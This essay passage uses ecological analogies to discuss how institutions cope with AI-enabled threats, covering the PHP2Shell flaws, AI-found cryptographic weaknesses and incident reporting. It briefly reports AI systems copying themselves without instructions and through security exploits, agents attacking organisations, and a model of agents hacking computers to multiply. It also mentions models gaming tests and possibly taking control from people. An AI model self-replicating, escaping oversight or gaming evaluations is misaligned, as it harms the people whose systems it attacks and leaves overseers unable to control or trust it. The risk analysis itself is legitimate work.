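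The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI will soon behave like an invasive species. In *Domesticated, not feral*, his 2026 reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but argued that they had overstated how close it is. *The Selfish Machine* takes a similar position and accepts that superintelligent AIs that "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies.

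Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this copying is not yet the result of evolution. They also argue that, because society could collapse, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This goes too far because it ignores the harm done by false alarms, which would lead an animal following the same rule to flee from everything and starve.

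Boudry's argument is a good reason to doubt that wild populations of AI are imminent, but it has little bearing on whether institutions would be naive toward AI agents. Agents don't have to evolve in the wild before they can attack an institution, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Researchers had used AI to help find the flaws, which were soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. The episode was an early test of how well institutions cope when AI makes attacks easier to develop.

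There had been signs of trouble for two years. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the engineer Mihail Kirov writes that he reported two problems in the same part of the code during a 2024 audit, and filed one only as a crash. According to the PHP Foundation, a developer fixing a problem from the audit then noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw. The security team thought an attack might be possible but knew of no way to carry one out. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work repeatedly stalled. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

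On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and Calif, a security company, independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif had a working attack. Another company, Wiz, reported another line of attack on 24 August. The team made the fix its top priority and released it 71 days after the first reports.

The team's earlier delay looks partly like naivety. When scarce experts needed a long time to turn a flaw into an attack, the lack of a known exploit was a fairly good sign that a repair could wait. That sign became less reassuring once AI greatly reduced the work involved. Prey make a similar mistake when they ignore the smell of a fox because such smells used to be harmless. But slow decisions and a shortage of staff would also have left PHP exposed to a determined human attacker, so unfamiliarity with AI explains only part of the delay.

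News of the flaws leaked on 20 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit them had begun on 17 October and became widespread shortly after the fixes came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that no one had reported mass exploitation.

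This outcome is encouraging, but the institutions deserve only some of the credit. For *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, Greig (2026) interviewed dozens of experts, who said most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Greig also reports that some of the attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals have used for years. The episode therefore tested how institutions respond to flaws that AI helped find, but not how they would respond to agents that attack on their own.

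It may also have produced an excessive response. Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the reaction was "mass hysteria". The lack of known break-ins does not settle this, because some sites may have escaped attack by going offline. If a break-in would cost a bank 200 times as much as a day offline, going offline for a day is worthwhile when it removes a risk of a break-in greater than 0.5%. On 21 October, few banks could have been confident that their risk was lower than that.

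*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained because an October fix had not fully worked. In response to the delay, the security team has begun to change its rules so that a majority can decide when members disagree.

### A warning about cryptography

In December 2026, institutions received a warning before any known attack. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on the 5th that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

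The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. People trusted these algorithms largely because human experts had tried for years to break them and failed. As with PHP, those failures turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could find.

Institutions nevertheless had a defence ready. The US standards agency NIST had already published standards based on different mathematics, because cryptographers expected quantum computers to one day break the older algorithms. The AI-discovered weaknesses do not affect these standards. As in the multipredator hypothesis, a defence against one threat also worked against another. This was partly luck, since a weakness in the new standards would have left institutions with no obvious replacement.

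The warning helps only those who act on it in time. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so other laboratories can probably find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended. A bank that needs three years to do the same will be safe only if no attacker finds the weaknesses before it finishes.

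Withholding the details also makes it harder for most institutions to decide which systems to replace first, because they know that something in their cryptography is weak but not what. Naming the algorithms would help them, but it would also help attackers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the two companies published their statement.

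### Will early failures teach enough?

For institutions, many of the incidents of 2026 were like small cane toads, which teach a predator to avoid toads without killing it. A man lost his place in a fitness class, and Yue lost some emails. Furze describes a more serious case in which a group of open-source agents took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region, but that government could recover and improve its security.

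Unlike quolls, institutions can learn from one another's failures if they hear about them. OpenAI's silence about the German website delayed this learning by several weeks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a hijacked website would probably not count. Companies are therefore least obliged to report the failures that are safest to learn from. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by also collecting reports of near misses.

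Institutions may also learn little about large failures from small ones. Learning to refuse toad sausages did little to protect monitor lizards from live toads. Similarly, an institution that learns to stop an AI assistant from jumping a queue may be no better prepared for thousands of agents working together.

Tests before release can miss rare failures. Müller and colleagues point out that testers judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which limits what they can find out about rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails badly once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the agent then performs a billion tasks after release, it will fail about 10,000 times. Provided that no single failure is catastrophic, the developer can limit the damage by first allowing only a million tasks, which will produce about ten failures, enough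 to reveal the problem.

Crawley and Tanaka show why the number of agents matters too. In their model, agents try to break into computers and use them to run more agents. The population grows if:

κp(N) > μ

Here N is the number of agents and p(N) is the probability that their joint attempt succeeds. A success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost during each attempt, for example when someone shuts them down. Suppose, with invented figures, that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the population grows only if attempts succeed more than 20% of the time. If ten agents succeed 5% of the time, they gain an average of 2.5% and lose 10% per attempt, and soon die out. If a thousand agents can pool their discoveries and succeed 30% of the time, they gain 15%, lose 10% and keep growing, even though no individual agent is more capable.

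Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it is one reason small groups of introduced animals often fail to establish themselves. Likewise, a safe test with ten AI agents does not show that a thousand would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measuring how their hacking ability grows, and repeating the process for each new model.

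The paper presents the model as a framework for discussion, not a forecast, and nobody has measured most of its quantities in the real world. The model also assumes that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If defenders notice a thousand agents sooner than ten, μ rises with N and the population may never take off.

Early failures will help only if they come before the serious ones. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. One of his concerns is that training may reward models for getting high scores rather than for helping people. In that case, a model might pass its tests because it has learned what the testers want to see, so the absence of small failures would not be reassuring.

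Boudry's doubts about an uncontrolled AI population count against at least one route to a takeover. But institutions also need time to respond to the failures they see. The PHP team took about two years to repair a flaw after its first signs appeared, and institutions that learn at that speed may have few chances to learn if AI improves quickly. *The Next Ecology* also points out that researchers now learn about new AI abilities mainly by studying the leading laboratories' models, and that rogue systems that improved themselves could develop abilities nobody had seen in those models.

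### Defences that do not require recognition

Some defences limit the damage from an agent even if nobody recognises it, much as heated shelters help frogs that cannot recognise the chytrid fungus. A bank can delay large payments, require a second approval and back up its records, whether or not it knows who or what is using an account. Delays and approvals are a kind of resistance because they stop some attacks, while backups are closer to tolerance because they reduce the harm from attacks that succeed.

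Using different systems for different jobs also helps. GeekWire gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected because it did not use CrowdStrike's software. Similarly, an institution that runs every important task on one AI model can lose all of them at once.

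These precautions cost money every day, much as general wariness takes up an animal's feeding time, so institutions need a way to decide when stricter controls are justified. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of risk from ecological models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for an AI deployment's ability to evolve, above which they should control how it copies itself. If regulators set such thresholds in advance, they would not have to agree during an emergency on what counts as dangerous.
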